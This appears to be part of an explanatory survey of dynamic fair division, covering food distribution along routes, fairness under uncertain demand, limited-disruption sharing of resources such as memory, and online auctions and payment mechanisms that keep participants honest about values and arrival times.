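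A second version had five foods and three kinds of people. A quarter were vegetarians, 30 percent ate everything, and 45 percent could use only prepared food. The values people placed on each food came from prices in a market that American food banks use to share out donations, with cereal at 3.9 and meat at 1.9. With several foods, each of Guarded-Hope's two shares becomes a bundle of foods, and the operators find the two bundles by maximising Nash welfare twice, once for a large crowd and once for a small one.

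Guarded-Hope wasted less food than a fixed cautious share did. Raising the envy limit from T<sup>−1/2</sup> to T<sup>−1/3</sup>, or from 0.1 to about 0.22 units on a route of 100 sites, reduced waste further but moved people away from the fair share. Sinclair and colleagues also tested two common rules of thumb that treat the average forecast as certain and recalculate the share at every site. These rules wasted nothing, because they gave everything left to the last site, but they did poorly on the fairness measures.

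The results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence about real routes. Sinclair and colleagues did not have visit-by-visit data, so they drew each simulated crowd independently from the same averages and standard deviations that the rule used to plan. The simulations therefore did not test how the rule performs when the forecast is wrong, and the researchers describe them as a proof of concept.

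### When shares are fixed before the need is known

The pantry's operators see each crowd before deciding what to give it, but an allocator often has to place resources in advance and can't move them afterwards. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, study this problem for groups whose needs are uncertain. They call an allocation fair if a person who needs the resource has the same chance of getting it in every group.

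In their example, a committee has two generators for two coastal villages. Each week, storms have a 40 percent chance of cutting power to two houses in village A and a 70 percent chance of cutting power to three houses in village B.

| Generators in A and B | Chance of help for a house in A | Chance of help for a house in B | Houses helped per week on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0% | 67% | 1.4 |
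| 1 and 1 | 50% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 2 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |

Sending both generators to B helps the most houses but leaves A with no chance of help. None of the three options is exactly fair, but a lottery can be. If the committee places one generator in each village with probability 0.8 and both in B with probability 0.2, every house that loses power has a 40 percent chance of help. This lottery helps an average of 1.16 houses a week, more than always placing one generator in each village.

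Donahue and Kleinberg define the price of fairness as the largest number of people an allocator could help, divided by the largest number it could help while being fair. For the lottery, this ratio is 1.4/1.16, or about 1.2. The ratio has no general upper limit when the allocator can only place whole units, or when it requires exactly equal chances. If the resource is divisible and the allocator lets chances differ between groups by up to α, the ratio is at most 1/α. This limit is high when α is small. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, it is 10.

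The price of fairness is much lower for some common patterns of need, and it disappears when every group's need follows the same distribution at a different scale. Suppose the numbers of sick people in two regions follow exponential distributions with averages of 100 and 200, and there are enough doctors for 150 patients. Placing enough doctors for 50 patients in the first region and 100 in the second helps the most people and gives every patient the same 39 percent chance of care. For power laws, in which very large needs are rare but not negligible, the price has an upper limit for a given number of groups, and Donahue and Kleinberg often found it to be around 1.1 when they calculated it directly.

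These results concern people's chances before anyone knows who will need help. Sinclair and colleagues object to relying on chances alone, because that treats one unit for certain and a one-in-ten chance of ten units as equal. Their own guarantees cover what people actually get, which is a stronger kind of fairness. It can't be achieved with generators that must be placed before the storm, because no placement can suit both a week when only A loses power and a week when only B does.

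### Predictions with a fallback

Guarded-Hope's guarantee no longer holds if the crowds exceed the forecast by more than the safety margin. "Learning-augmented" algorithms also use a prediction, often from machine learning, but still guarantee some level of performance if the prediction is wrong. Researchers judge them by how well they do when the prediction is right (consistency) and when it is wrong (robustness).

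*Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (Neoh, Peters and Teh, 2026) applies this approach to indivisible goods that arrive one at a time and go to a fixed group of people. The allocator must assign each item as soon as it arrives and can't take it back. The fairness it can guarantee depends heavily on what it knows about future items.

- With no information, it can't guarantee each person any fixed fraction of their maximin share, however small.
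- If it knows how much each person values all the goods put together, it can bring everyone to within one item of an equal share. That means each person would have at least 1/n of the total value, by their own estimate, if they received one more item. But with three or more people, it still can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximin share.
- If it knows every value that will appear for each person, but not the order, it can guarantee everyone slightly more than three quarters of their maximin share. This equals the best guarantee known for an allocator that sees all the goods at once.

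Neoh and colleagues then allow the predictions to be wrong. The guarantees weaken gradually as the error grows, and a small error reduces fairness only slightly.

Their results don't carry over directly to people who come and go, because the allocator can't make up for a mistake once someone has left. For a single divisible good, though, an allocator that knows the maximum number of people who could come has a simple way to guard against a wrong forecast. Suppose the van with 600 kilograms has a forecast of 200 people and a firm maximum of 300. The operators would give each person 3 kilograms if they trusted the forecast completely and 2 if they ignored it. As a compromise, they could give 2.25 kilograms to each of the first 200 people and divide the other 150 kilograms among any who come later. If the forecast is right, everyone gets 75 percent of the fair share and 150 kilograms are wasted.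 If 300 people come, the last 100 get 1.5 kilograms each, which is also 75 percent of the fair share.

### Drift, judgement and the last site

Forecasts based on past visits go wrong when conditions change. Sinclair and colleagues reply that their proofs require only a limit on forecast error. After operators update the forecast for the remaining sites with what they have already seen, its error must grow no faster than the square root of the number of sites left. Crowds therefore don't have to be independent, and can depend on the weather or a local event.

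It doesn't cover a lasting change that the operators failed to foresee. If a factory closes and every crowd grows by 20 percent, the forecast errors no longer cancel out, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of sites. Suppose that in the ten-site example 120 people come to every site instead of 100. Guarded-Hope gives each person at the first nine sites the lower share of 1 kilogram. The truck then reaches the last site with 20 kilograms for 120 people, or 0.17 kilograms each, when an equal share would have been 0.92. Updating the forecast wouldn't help, because in the version that Sinclair and colleagues describe, the lower share is already fixed and new information affects only when the operators can give the upper share. An operator who saw three large crowds in a row would do better to reduce the lower share. Later sites would then get less than earlier ones, but no site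 would be left with almost nothing. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* leaves changing patterns of supply and demand as an open problem.

The records may also be misleading. Donahue and Kleinberg describe earlier work by Elzayn and colleagues on allocators that see only how many people they served, not how many needed help. If a clinic has room for 50 patients and treats 50 every day, its records don't show whether 60 people needed care each day or 200.

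Another objection is that choosing the envy limit is a value judgement, which can't be settled by a theorem. Sinclair and colleagues would agree, since they argue against single objectives because such objectives hide this judgement. The trade-off curve shows an operator that halving envy will roughly double waste, but not whether that is worth doing. The answer depends partly on what happens to the leftovers. If they are tins that can go out on the next trip, leftovers do little harm and the operator can keep envy near zero. Leftover hot meals have to be thrown away, so a higher envy limit makes sense.

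The measures also reflect some judgements. Counterfactual envy counts a kilogram too much and a kilogram too little equally, although a shortage matters far more to a hungry family. In the model, each extra kilogram is worth as much as the one before. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone symmetrically ignores whatever has made it harder for some people to get food.

The people at the last site have the strongest complaint because they bear most of the error when the forecast fails. They get only what remains if crowds are larger than planned, and they get the surplus if crowds are smaller and the operator wants an empty truck. Rules that only try to raise the smallest share don't penalize giving them that surplus, but Sinclair and colleagues count it as envy. Their measures therefore reveal unfairness at the end of the route but don't prevent it, so a village that is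 always last faces this risk every week.

Operators can reduce the risk by phoning the later sites before setting out, and Sinclair and colleagues note that their method can use such information. Operators can also change the order of the route from week to week so that no village is always last. Guarded-Hope takes the order as given, and Sinclair and colleagues leave schedule design to future work.

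## Take back a little from present holders

An allocator of memory, land or radio frequencies can reduce what present holders have whenever someone new arrives, whereas a food van's driver can't take back food from the villages already served. On the view that allocators should do this, nobody should keep a larger share merely because they came first, and nothing needs to be left unused for people who may never come.

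### Sharing the burden of a new arrival

This view rests on population monotonicity, the principle that nobody already present should gain from an arrival and nobody who stays should lose from a departure. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, published in 1983, goes further and requires everyone to contribute if supporting an additional person takes sacrifices. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, treats the principle as one case of solidarity, the idea that everyone's welfare should move in the same direction when circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible.

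Equal division of a single uniform good always meets this principle. With several goods, even a market with equal budgets can violate it. Suppose there are 6 kilograms of rice and 6 of beans. Dana eats only rice, and Eli eats rice and beans in equal amounts. Each has one token. There are more beans than Eli can use, so beans are free, and rice costs a third of a token per kilogram. Dana gets 3 kilograms of rice, and Eli gets 3 kilograms of each food. Then Farah, who eats only beans, arrives with one token. Both foods now cost a quarter of a token per kilogram. Farah buys 4 kilograms of beans, Eli buys 2 kilograms of each food, and Dana buys 4 kilograms of rice. Dana gains from Farah's arrival because Eli must now pay for beans and has less to spend on rice.

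Thomson reports that monotonicity requirements are very restrictive in the standard model of dividing several goods if the allocation must also be envy-free and efficient. This conflict depends on people's tastes, since the Nash rule is population-monotonic for a divisible cake when values are additive. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show in *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting* that other common cake-cutting methods violate population monotonicity.

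A practical difficulty remains even with one uniform good. If everybody contributes to each newcomer's share, every arrival interrupts everybody.

### Fairness with a limited number of cuts

Vardi and colleagues limit the interruptions directly. In their model, people share one uniform resource, such as memory, and arrive and leave in any order. When someone arrives, the allocator may reduce the shares of only a fixed number of present holders. When someone leaves, it must not reduce the share of anyone who stays. It may increase anyone's share at any time, because a user can ignore extra memory.

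The fairness ratio is the smallest share anyone holds divided by an equal share. If four people are present and the smallest share is a fifth of the resource, the ratio is 1/5 ÷ 1/4 = 0.8. A rule's score is the lowest ratio it produces at any moment.

Suppose there is room for three people and the allocator may cut one share per arrival. Starting with a less equal split works better than the obvious rule of halving the largest share each time.

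| People present | Shares if the allocator halves the largest | Shares if it starts unequally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 4/7, 3/7 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/7, 2/7, 2/7 |
| Lowest fairness ratio | 3/4 | 6/7 |

To find the best split between the first two people, let s be the smaller share. The fairness ratio is s ÷ 1/2, or 2s. When the third person arrives, the allocator splits the larger share, 1 − s, equally between its holder and the newcomer. Each gets (1 − s)/2, so the ratio is 3(1 − s)/2. Raising s improves the ratio at two people and worsens it at three, so the best s makes the two ratios equal. Solving 2s = 3(1 − s)/2 gives s = 3/7 and a ratio of 6/7.

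Unequal early shares help because the cap limits how many people's shares the allocator may reduce, not how much it may take from each. Reducing one person's share frees enough for a newcomer only if that person holds more than an equal share. If 99 people held equal shares and a hundredth arrived, the allocator would have to split one person's share in two, and the ratio would fall to about 0.5.

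The general rule uses a target ratio, σ. When the t-th person arrives, the allocator gives them σ/t of the resource and cuts as many of the largest holders to σ/t as the cap permits. If the cap allows at least one cut per arrival, the allocator can give any leftover to the largest holder, so the whole resource is in use. Vardi and colleagues prove that this rule can reach any ratio that any other method can reach under the same cap.

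To find the highest feasible target, they first run the rule with σ = 1 and see how far the sum of the shares exceeds the supply. In the three-person case, the final shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 7/6, so the allocator has to multiply every share by 6/7.

With one cut per arrival, everyone is guaranteed at least 72.7 percent of an equal share in a system with room for 100 people, and 72.1 percent in one with room for a billion. The guarantee barely falls because each holder keeps the same share until the number of people has roughly doubled since that holder's last cut. The largest share is therefore only about twice the smallest in a system of any size. With 100 people present, shares range from about 0.7 to 1.4 percent of the resource. The earlier rule that never cuts anyone's share guarantees only 19 percent of an equal share for 100 people.

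If the allocator in the earlier memory example plans for 60 users and cuts one share per arrival, it makes 59 cuts instead of 1,770, and nobody ever has less than 73 percent of an equal share. For d cuts per arrival, the guaranteed minimum fraction of an equal share in a system of unlimited size is 1/((d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Cuts allowed | Guaranteed fairness ratio, however many people come |
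|---|---|
| Five per arrival | 0.914 |
| Two per arrival | 0.822 |
| One per arrival | 0.721 |
| One every two arrivals | 0.607 |
| One every three arrivals | 0.541 |

In the last two rows, the allocator has to keep part of the resource idle for arrivals that bring no cut. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (2017) shows that the ratio falls slowly as cuts become rarer, declining with the logarithm of the longest run of arrivals without a cut.

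Vardi and colleagues say that one cut per 20,000 arrivals still guarantees everyone a tenth of an equal share. By their formulas, the guarantee is 10.1 percent once the system is large, but between 9.4 and 9.5 percent at its lowest point earlier on. They suggest allowing a few extra cuts at the start, since the worst moment often comes when few people are present.

When somebody leaves, the allocator gives their share to the others so that the share sizes are the same as if that person had never come. Suppose three people hold 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. If the person with 3/7 leaves, the allocator raises one of the remaining shares to 4/7 and the other to 3/7. If someone with 2/7 leaves, it raises the other 2/7 share to 4/7 and doesn't change the 3/7 share. In both cases the shares are now 4/7 and 3/7, the sizes the allocator needs when the next person arrives, and nobody who stays has lost anything.

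Taking from the largest holder whenever someone arrives satisfies population monotonicity, but it doesn't spread the burden as the 1983 principle requires, because only one person gives up resources for each newcomer. The burden passes from person to person as the largest holder changes, and early arrivals don't keep their advantage.

The guarantee is weaker when people value parts of the resource differently. *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (2018) guarantees each of n people only a fraction of an equal share, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as n grows. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* proves that finding the best allocations of several resources is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large cases. This holds even if the allocator knows everyone's needs in advance and each person either needs a given resource or doesn't.

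### Claims of different sizes

Some claimants are entitled to more than others, perhaps because their work is more urgent or they paid more. In *Dynamic Weighted Fairness with Minimal Disruptions* (Im, Moseley and colleagues, 2020), each computing job has a weight, and its fair share is that weight divided by the total weight of all jobs present.

A fixed cap on the number of changes per arrival no longer works when jobs have different weights. Suppose 100 jobs of weight 1 are running with 1 percent of the resource each, and a job of weight 900 arrives. Its fair share is 90 percent. Giving it even a quarter of that takes 22.5 percent of the resource, so the allocator has to reduce the shares of at least 23 jobs at once. Im and colleagues therefore count how many times each job's share changes over time, including increases.

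If jobs arrive but never leave, very few changes to their shares are enough. Suppose each new job has twice the weight of the one before. The newest job's fair share is about 1/2, the next newest job's is about 1/4, and so on. Each arrival halves the fair share of every older job, so an allocator that followed the fair shares exactly would have to change every older job's share at each arrival.

Im and colleagues' simplest method uses a few fixed levels instead. The newest job gets 1/2, the next two get 1/4 each, the next four get 1/16 each, and the next eight get 1/256 each. These shares add up to about 1.28, so the allocator divides them all by that number, which leaves each job with at least about 78 percent of its fair share. A job's share changes only when it becomes the second newest, the fourth newest, the eighth newest and so on, so it changes nine times over 1,000 arrivals instead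 of 999. The method works because the older jobs' fair shares are so small that rounding them up adds little to the total.

With levels spaced still further apart, the number of changes per job grows only in proportion to log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1. For 65,536 jobs, log* n is 4. No deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, but the proof for arbitrary weights guarantees each job only 1/24 of its fair share.

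Departures make weighted claims much harder to handle, though they cause no difficulty when all claims are equal. A heavy job's arrival can force the allocator to cut the shares of many small jobs. When the heavy job leaves, the small jobs are again entitled to larger shares, and the next heavy job forces the same cuts. Im and colleagues prove that for any deterministic rule that guarantees each job a fixed fraction of its fair share, some sequence of arrivals and departures makes the number of changes per job grow as a power of n.

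That sequence requires the heavy jobs to be timed to do the most damage. If the heavy jobs are determined at random, a randomized rule can keep every job at or above a quarter of its fair share, with an average of at most five changes per arrival or departure. This is reassuring for a cluster with many unrelated users, but less so for one where the heavy jobs come and go on a schedule.

### Moving whole items

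When goods can't be divided, the allocator has to move them one by one. *Fair Division in a Variable Setting* (Chandramouleeswaran, Nimbhorkar and Rathi, 2024) studies how to restore envy-freeness up to one good after somebody joins with nothing, somebody loses an item, or tastes change. Each transfer has to be "valid", meaning it doesn't create or worsen envy that goes beyond one item.

If everyone values the items in the same way, a simple procedure always works. At each step, the allocator takes the best item from the person who would still have the most valuable bundle without it, and gives that item to whoever has the least. Suppose two people hold six identical laptops each and a third person joins. After one transfer the holdings are 5, 6 and 1, after two they are 5, 5 and 2, and after four everyone has 4. No item moves more than once, so there are never more transfers than items.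 But finding the smallest number of valid transfers is NP-hard, even when everyone has the same tastes and the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values.

When tastes differ, valid transfers may not be able to restore fairness. *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five items. Gita and Hugo each hold two items that are useless to them but useful to the other. Ines holds one item that everybody wants, and she values all five items equally. If Gita and Hugo swap one item each, the allocation becomes fair, but every single transfer creates new envy. For instance, if Gita first gives Hugo an item, Hugo has three items and Ines has one, so Ines envies him even if one of his items is ignored.

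An allocator that can make both moves at once doesn't have this problem, so Bredereck and colleagues drop the condition on intermediate steps and count only the items that change hands. Finding the smallest number of such items is still NP-hard, even with two people.

The total number of reallocations can also be large if fairness has to hold at every moment. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) cites a proof that when goods arrive one at a time, an allocator that knows nothing about future goods may have to reallocate about once for every six arrivals to stay envy-free up to one good, even with only two people.

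### The case for protecting present holders

An allocator can take back shares only of goods that aren't consumed by use, and even then a cut can destroy work as well as move resources. Suppose jobs share a computer's memory, each job takes one minute to restart after its share is cut, and a new user arrives every minute. If the allocator divides the memory equally again at each arrival, every job spends all its time restarting. If it cuts only one job's share at each arrival and there are 60 users, only one job in 60 is restarting at any moment.

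Vardi and colleagues cite evidence that interruption can be worthwhile. A team led by Isard at Microsoft compared ways of scheduling jobs on a cluster, with and without a fairness requirement and with and without permission to interrupt jobs. Every scheduler they tried performed best overall when it had to be fair and could interrupt jobs. But computing jobs can usually start again after an interruption, so this result is only weak evidence about cases like a family having to give up part of its farm.

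The fairness ratio is also based on the assumption that half the memory is worth half as much to its holder, which Vardi and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A job that needs 40 gigabytes may be unable to run with 20, so a cut that looks moderate could make the remaining memory useless for that job. They also mention a software company whose important program needs only a few more seconds when 100 people join. The company might reasonably make the newcomers wait, although the fairness ratio would then be zero.

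Holders can also object that they have made plans that depend on their current share. Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, give the example of research teams sharing specialised chips. A team that loses a chip may lack the capacity for experiments it has planned or a service it already runs. Its complaint is that giving up a chip will harm it more than never having had one would have. This is different from claiming a larger share for having come first, which John and Millum reject.

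This objection is weaker if holders knew from the start that their shares could shrink. Under the rule with one cut per arrival, a user can expect a cut each time the number of users roughly doubles, and can plan for it. The objection is much stronger where the allocator promised that a share would be permanent, or where holders bought their shares on that understanding.

Segal-Halevi (2016), in *Redividing the Cake*, works out how much an allocator can guarantee to newcomers while protecting present holders. His examples include new broadcasters who need radio frequencies and landless citizens who need land. Suppose the allocator promises every holder at least a fraction w of the value they had, and promises everyone at least a fraction r of an equal share. It can always keep both promises if r + w is at most 1, and otherwise it sometimes can't.

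The worst case is a landlord who owns all the land. If there are n people, the n − 1 who have no land must together get (n − 1)r/n of it, which is close to r when n is large, so the landlord can keep little more than 1 − r. For a uniform good, the allocator can keep both promises by collecting a fraction r of what each person holds and dividing the total equally. With r = 1/2, nobody loses more than half of what they had, and everybody has at least half of an equal share.

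Segal-Halevi also explains why landowners might agree to such a reform. If they think there is a 40 percent chance that they will lose all their land in a revolt, they expect to keep 60 percent of it on average without a reform. They would then accept a reform that guarantees them 60 percent, and everyone else could have at least 40 percent of an equal share.

Pooling takes something from every holder but limits how much each one loses, whereas a cap on the number of cuts spares most holders but can take a large share from one of them. Under the cap in the three-person example, the person with 4/7 loses half of it when the third person arrives, while the person with 3/7 loses nothing.

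People usually want a single connected plot of land, which raises a further problem. Segal-Halevi proves that when the land is a strip and each person must have one unbroken piece, no fixed fraction w of old value can be guaranteed to every holder. Even guaranteeing each person something of value can mean cutting one holder to 1/n of what they had. He proposes a weaker rule that protects most holders instead of all. For example, at least two thirds of people can keep at least a third of their old value, while everyone gets at least a third of an equal share. He suggests that this may be enough in a democracy, where a reform needs the support of a large majority but not of everyone.

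Huang and Teh consider the strongest protection, under which no reassignment may leave any holder worse off. In their setting, the people stay the same while new items arrive, and the allocator may move old items to improve the division. If it must replace each item it takes with one the holder values at least as much, it can guarantee each person 2/3 of their maximin share when there are two people, 1/2 when there are three, and about 19 percent when there are 100.

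The allocator can do much better if it only has to preserve the total value of each person's bundle. It could then replace a person's two chips worth 3 units each with one worth 7, which leaves that person better off and frees the two chips for others. Under this rule, two people can each have their full maximin share, and people in any larger group can each have more than half of theirs.

These guarantees depend on a growing supply, so they don't cover the case in which a new person arrives and no new resources do.

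## Serve whoever values it most and charge for the effect on others

Most of the rules so far start from equal shares, even if some people end up with more. Another approach gives each unit to whoever would gain most from it. If an hour on a shared computer is worth 100 to one research team and 20 to another, the team that values it at 100 gets it, regardless of which team came first or how many hours each has already had. When people come and go, the aim is the largest total gain over time, including the gains of people who arrive later.

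Allocators usually can't observe how much people would gain, so they have to ask, and people will exaggerate if there is no penalty for it. Payments can remove the reason to exaggerate. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A team that values the hour at 100 can't lower its price by bidding 90, because its own bid affects only whether it wins. If it bids 120, the only difference is that it may win at a price above 100.

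### Choosing when to appear

This reasoning fails when people can choose which auction to enter. Friedman and Parkes (2003), in *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, consider a café with a limited number of wireless connections. A customer who finds the price high may delay a request, hoping the price will fall. The allocator therefore needs honest reports of arrival times as well as values. It also has to decide before later customers can report anything.

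Parkes (2007) gives an example in *Online Mechanisms*. Jane makes one ice cream cone an hour, and a cone melts if nobody buys it. Jonas values a cone at 100 and Kavya values one at 80, and both are there for two hours. Lena, who values a cone at 60, comes only in the second hour. Jane holds a Vickrey auction every hour. If everyone bids honestly, Jonas wins the first cone for 80 and Kavya wins the second for 60.

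Jonas can do better by hiding until the second hour. Kavya then gets the first cone for free, and Jonas outbids Lena and pays 60. He could also bid 61 from the start. Kavya would then win the first cone for 61, and he would again pay 60 for the second.

Either lie saves Jonas 20 and wastes nothing, since he and Kavya both still get a cone. But Kavya has the same reason to hide. If both hide, the first cone melts, only Jonas gets one, and the total value falls from 180 to 100.

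### Prices that don't reward waiting

Parkes's repair changes only the price. Each cone still goes to the highest bidder who doesn't have one. On leaving, each winner pays their critical value, which is the lowest bid that would have won them a cone at some point during their stay, given everyone else's bids.

| Hours Jonas says he is there | His critical value |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Second only | 60 |
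| First only | 80 |

If Jonas is there for both hours, he would lose the first cone to Kavya with a bid of 61 but win the second against Lena. He therefore pays 60, even though his actual bid of 100 wins him the first cone. Kavya also pays 60, and Jonas no longer gains anything by hiding or bidding low.

The repair works for any monotone rule, meaning one under which every winner would also have won with a higher bid, an earlier arrival or a later departure. Under such a rule, a longer stay never raises the critical value, the lowest bid that would eventually have won, because it gives the person at least as many chances to win. Someone who can report a shorter stay than their real one, but not a longer one, therefore gets their lowest available price by reporting it honestly. *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) proves that payments can make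 a rule strategyproof if and only if the rule is monotone. The price may depend on the arrival and departure times a person reports, but not on the value they report. *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (2025) uses the same kind of price in a market where buyers and goods both arrive at random.

All this assumes that people can hide their presence but can't fake it. Suppose Jonas has to leave after the first hour. If he is honest, he pays 80. If he claims he will stay for both hours, he still gets the first cone but pays only his critical value of 60.

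People can rarely report arriving earlier than they really do, since they may not yet know about the auction or what they want from it. It is harder to prevent them from claiming they can wait longer than they really can. A café can require customers to stay for the whole period they reported, and a computing service can run a job immediately but withhold the results until the customer's stated departure time. Parkes shows that without such checks, no truthful auction that avoids randomness and never charges people more than they bid can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total value.

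Bids also have to stay private. Suppose Lena can see earlier bids and decides to bid 1,000 if anyone has bid 100, and 60 otherwise. Jonas would then pay 80 if he honestly bid 100, but only 60 if he bid 90. Parkes calls Lena's strategy crazy, and honesty is still Jonas's best choice if everyone else is honest too.

Gujar and Faltings show in *Online Auctions for Dynamic Assignment* that a truthful auction must never leave anyone worse off for arriving earlier or leaving later, since that person would then pretend to have a shorter stay. This is compatible with John and Millum's view that being first gives no one a stronger claim, because the allocator avoids penalising early arrivals only so that they have no reason to conceal when they arrived. The same problem can arise without money. One of the methods for exchanging items in *Online Housing Market* (2025) lets a person gain by reporting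 a late arrival.

### What honesty costs without a forecast

Serving the highest bidder at every step can lose up to half of the possible value. Suppose Jonas values a cone at 100 and can stay for two hours, while Kavya values one at 99 and must leave after one. Nobody else comes. Jonas gets the first cone, Kavya leaves with nothing, and the second cone melts. The total value is 100, but Jane could have raised it to 199 by serving Kavya first and Jonas second.

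The rule always achieves at least half the value of the best plan an allocator could make if it knew the future. If someone gets a cone under that plan but not under the rule, the rule must have sold that cone to someone else who values it at least as much. Each winner can displace only one person in this way, so the value the rule misses is never more than the value it achieves.

Jane might try to do better by serving people who are about to leave if their bids are close to the top bid. Parkes reports that one such algorithm guarantees about 62 percent of the best possible total, but it isn't monotone. If Jane serves Kavya first and someone who values a cone at 1,000 arrives in the second hour, Jonas gets nothing because he was patient. He would have done better to say he had to leave after the first hour. Parkes proves that no truthful auction of the kind described above can guarantee more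 than half, even when people can't fake their presence.

If there is only one item to sell and people arrive in the worst possible order, no fixed fraction can be guaranteed. If the order is random, the allocator can first observe about 37 percent of the bidders. If the highest bidder among them is still present, that person gets the item and pays the second-highest bid so far. Otherwise, the item goes to the next person who at least matches the highest bid so far, and they pay that earlier bid. In a large group, the person who values the item most has at least about a 37 percent chance of getting it.

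Early bidders need a chance to win, or they would delay bidding. In one of Parkes's examples, a bidder who values the item at 6 arrives first and gets nothing if the allocator observes the early bids without letting any of them win. The same bidder could win the item for 4 by arriving late.

Gujar and Faltings simulated four rules for assigning several items. The two that relied on observing early bidders in this way did well mainly when many people competed for the items. With less competition, simpler rules did better, including one that lets each arrival take their favourite remaining item for free. A strong worst-case guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how well a rule will do when few people are competing.

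### Charging for losses to people who haven't arrived

An allocator with a forecast can account for future claimants when it sets the price. In *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, Parkes and Singh assume that everyone knows the probabilities of different arrivals, lengths of stay and values. The allocator chooses the plan with the highest expected total value and charges each person for the expected loss they impose on others. This extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which does the same for a fixed group.

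Suppose an allocator has one unit left. Mira values it at 50 and has to leave today. There is a 40 percent chance that someone who values it at 100 will come tomorrow, and otherwise nobody will. Keeping the unit is worth 40 on average, so the allocator gives it to Mira and charges her 40. If the chance were 60 percent, keeping the unit would be worth 60, and Mira would get nothing.

In general, a person pays the value they receive minus the amount by which their presence raises the expected total. Mira receives a value of 50 and her presence raises the total from 40 to 50, so she pays 50 − 10 = 40 and gains 10. Everyone's expected gain equals their contribution to the total, so they gain most from the report that leads the allocator to the best plan. This is the truthful report if the forecast is right and everyone else is honest.

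However, Mira pays the allocator, not tomorrow's claimant. If that person arrives, the unit will be gone and they will receive no compensation, even though their possible loss affected the decision and the price.

When everyone can be served eventually, people pay only for the delay they cause. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) shows this for a facility that completes one task per period. Suppose three tasks are worth 100, 80 and 60 if done now, and each loses a tenth of its remaining value with every period of delay. The facility does the most valuable task first, which delays the other two by one period. The owner of the second task loses 8 and the owner of the third loses 5.4, so the owner of the first pays 13.4. In a one-off auction for a single slot, that owner would have paid 80.

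The allocator must also be free to wait. Suppose Mira can stay until tomorrow. The best plan is then to hold the unit for one day, give it to the newcomer if one comes, and otherwise give it to Mira. This plan is worth (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 50) = 70 on average, so Mira's contribution is now 30.

If the allocator had to decide as soon as Mira appeared, it would give her the unit for 40, and she would gain only 10. If she hid until tomorrow, she would have a 60 percent chance of being the only person there and getting the unit for nothing. That chance is worth 30 to her. Parkes and Singh prove that the mechanism can't be truthful if people are patient and delaying a decision would improve the plan. If the allocator can itself delay the decision, people have no reason to hide.

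There is more than one way to collect the payments. Parkes and Singh calculate Mira's contribution when she arrives and settle her payment once the allocator has decided whether she gets the unit. Bergemann and Välimäki charge people in each period for the loss they impose at that point.

| Payment method | If the newcomer comes (40%) | If nobody comes (60%) | Mira's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
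| Parkes and Singh | No unit, receives 30 | Gets the unit, pays 20 | 30 |
| Bergemann and Välimäki | No unit, pays nothing | Gets the unit, pays nothing | 30 |

Mira's average gain is the same, but under Bergemann and Välimäki's method, anyone who no longer affects the allocation stops paying or receiving money. When preferences are diverse enough, theirs is the only efficient mechanism that has this property, keeps people honest and makes it worthwhile to stay at every stage. They report that Cavallo, Parkes and Singh proposed similar payments in 2006, with the weaker guarantee that joining is worthwhile when judged in advance.

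### When the forecast is wrong

Friedman and Parkes prove that these payments make honesty the best choice in every case only if nobody could raise the total value by reporting late or falsely. Few rules meet this condition without information about the future. The usual, weaker guarantee is that honesty is best on average if the forecast is correct and everyone else is honest.

Even with a correct forecast, people may regret having been honest. Suppose Mira truthfully says she can stay, the newcomer comes, and Mira gets nothing. Had she claimed she was leaving today, she would have paid 40 for the unit and gained 10. Bergemann and Välimäki's guarantee allows for this regret, because it makes honesty the best choice only given what people know when they report.

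A wrong forecast can make the lie worthwhile from the start. Suppose the allocator still believes the chance of a newcomer is 40 percent, but Mira knows it is 90 percent. Under Bergemann and Välimäki's payments, if she is honest, she has only a 10 percent chance of getting a unit she values at 50, so she gains 5 on average. If she claims to be leaving today, she gains 10 for certain. A newcomer who values the unit at 100 will then probably arrive and find it gone.

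A forecast may also have to change in response to the bids. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) gives an example in which high demand today suggests high demand tomorrow. On a scale of 100, Nils is present only today, and Olga, who arrives tomorrow, will value the unit at either 100 or nothing. The chance that she values it at 100 is one third if Nils's value is below 50 and two thirds otherwise, so keeping the unit for her is worth about 33 in the first case and 67 in the second.

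The efficient rule gives Nils the unit if he values it at 45 but not if he values it at 60. The rule therefore isn't monotone, and no price set today can ensure that he reports his value truthfully. If he values the unit at 60, he can claim 45 and win it. Someone who values it at 45 would pay at most 45, so at any price that person would accept, Nils gains at least 15.

The allocator can solve this by billing Nils tomorrow for whatever value Olga reports. If his true value is 60, he would expect to pay 67 and would no longer want the unit. But the allocator must be able to collect money from Nils after he leaves, and the solution fails if Olga always claims a value of 100.

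New markets may have no reliable forecast. Gujar and Faltings give this as a reason to prefer auctions that don't need one. They add that participants may not understand the more complex payments. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) studies an allocator that has to learn how its environment works. It proves efficiency, honesty and voluntary participation for the version in which the environment is known.

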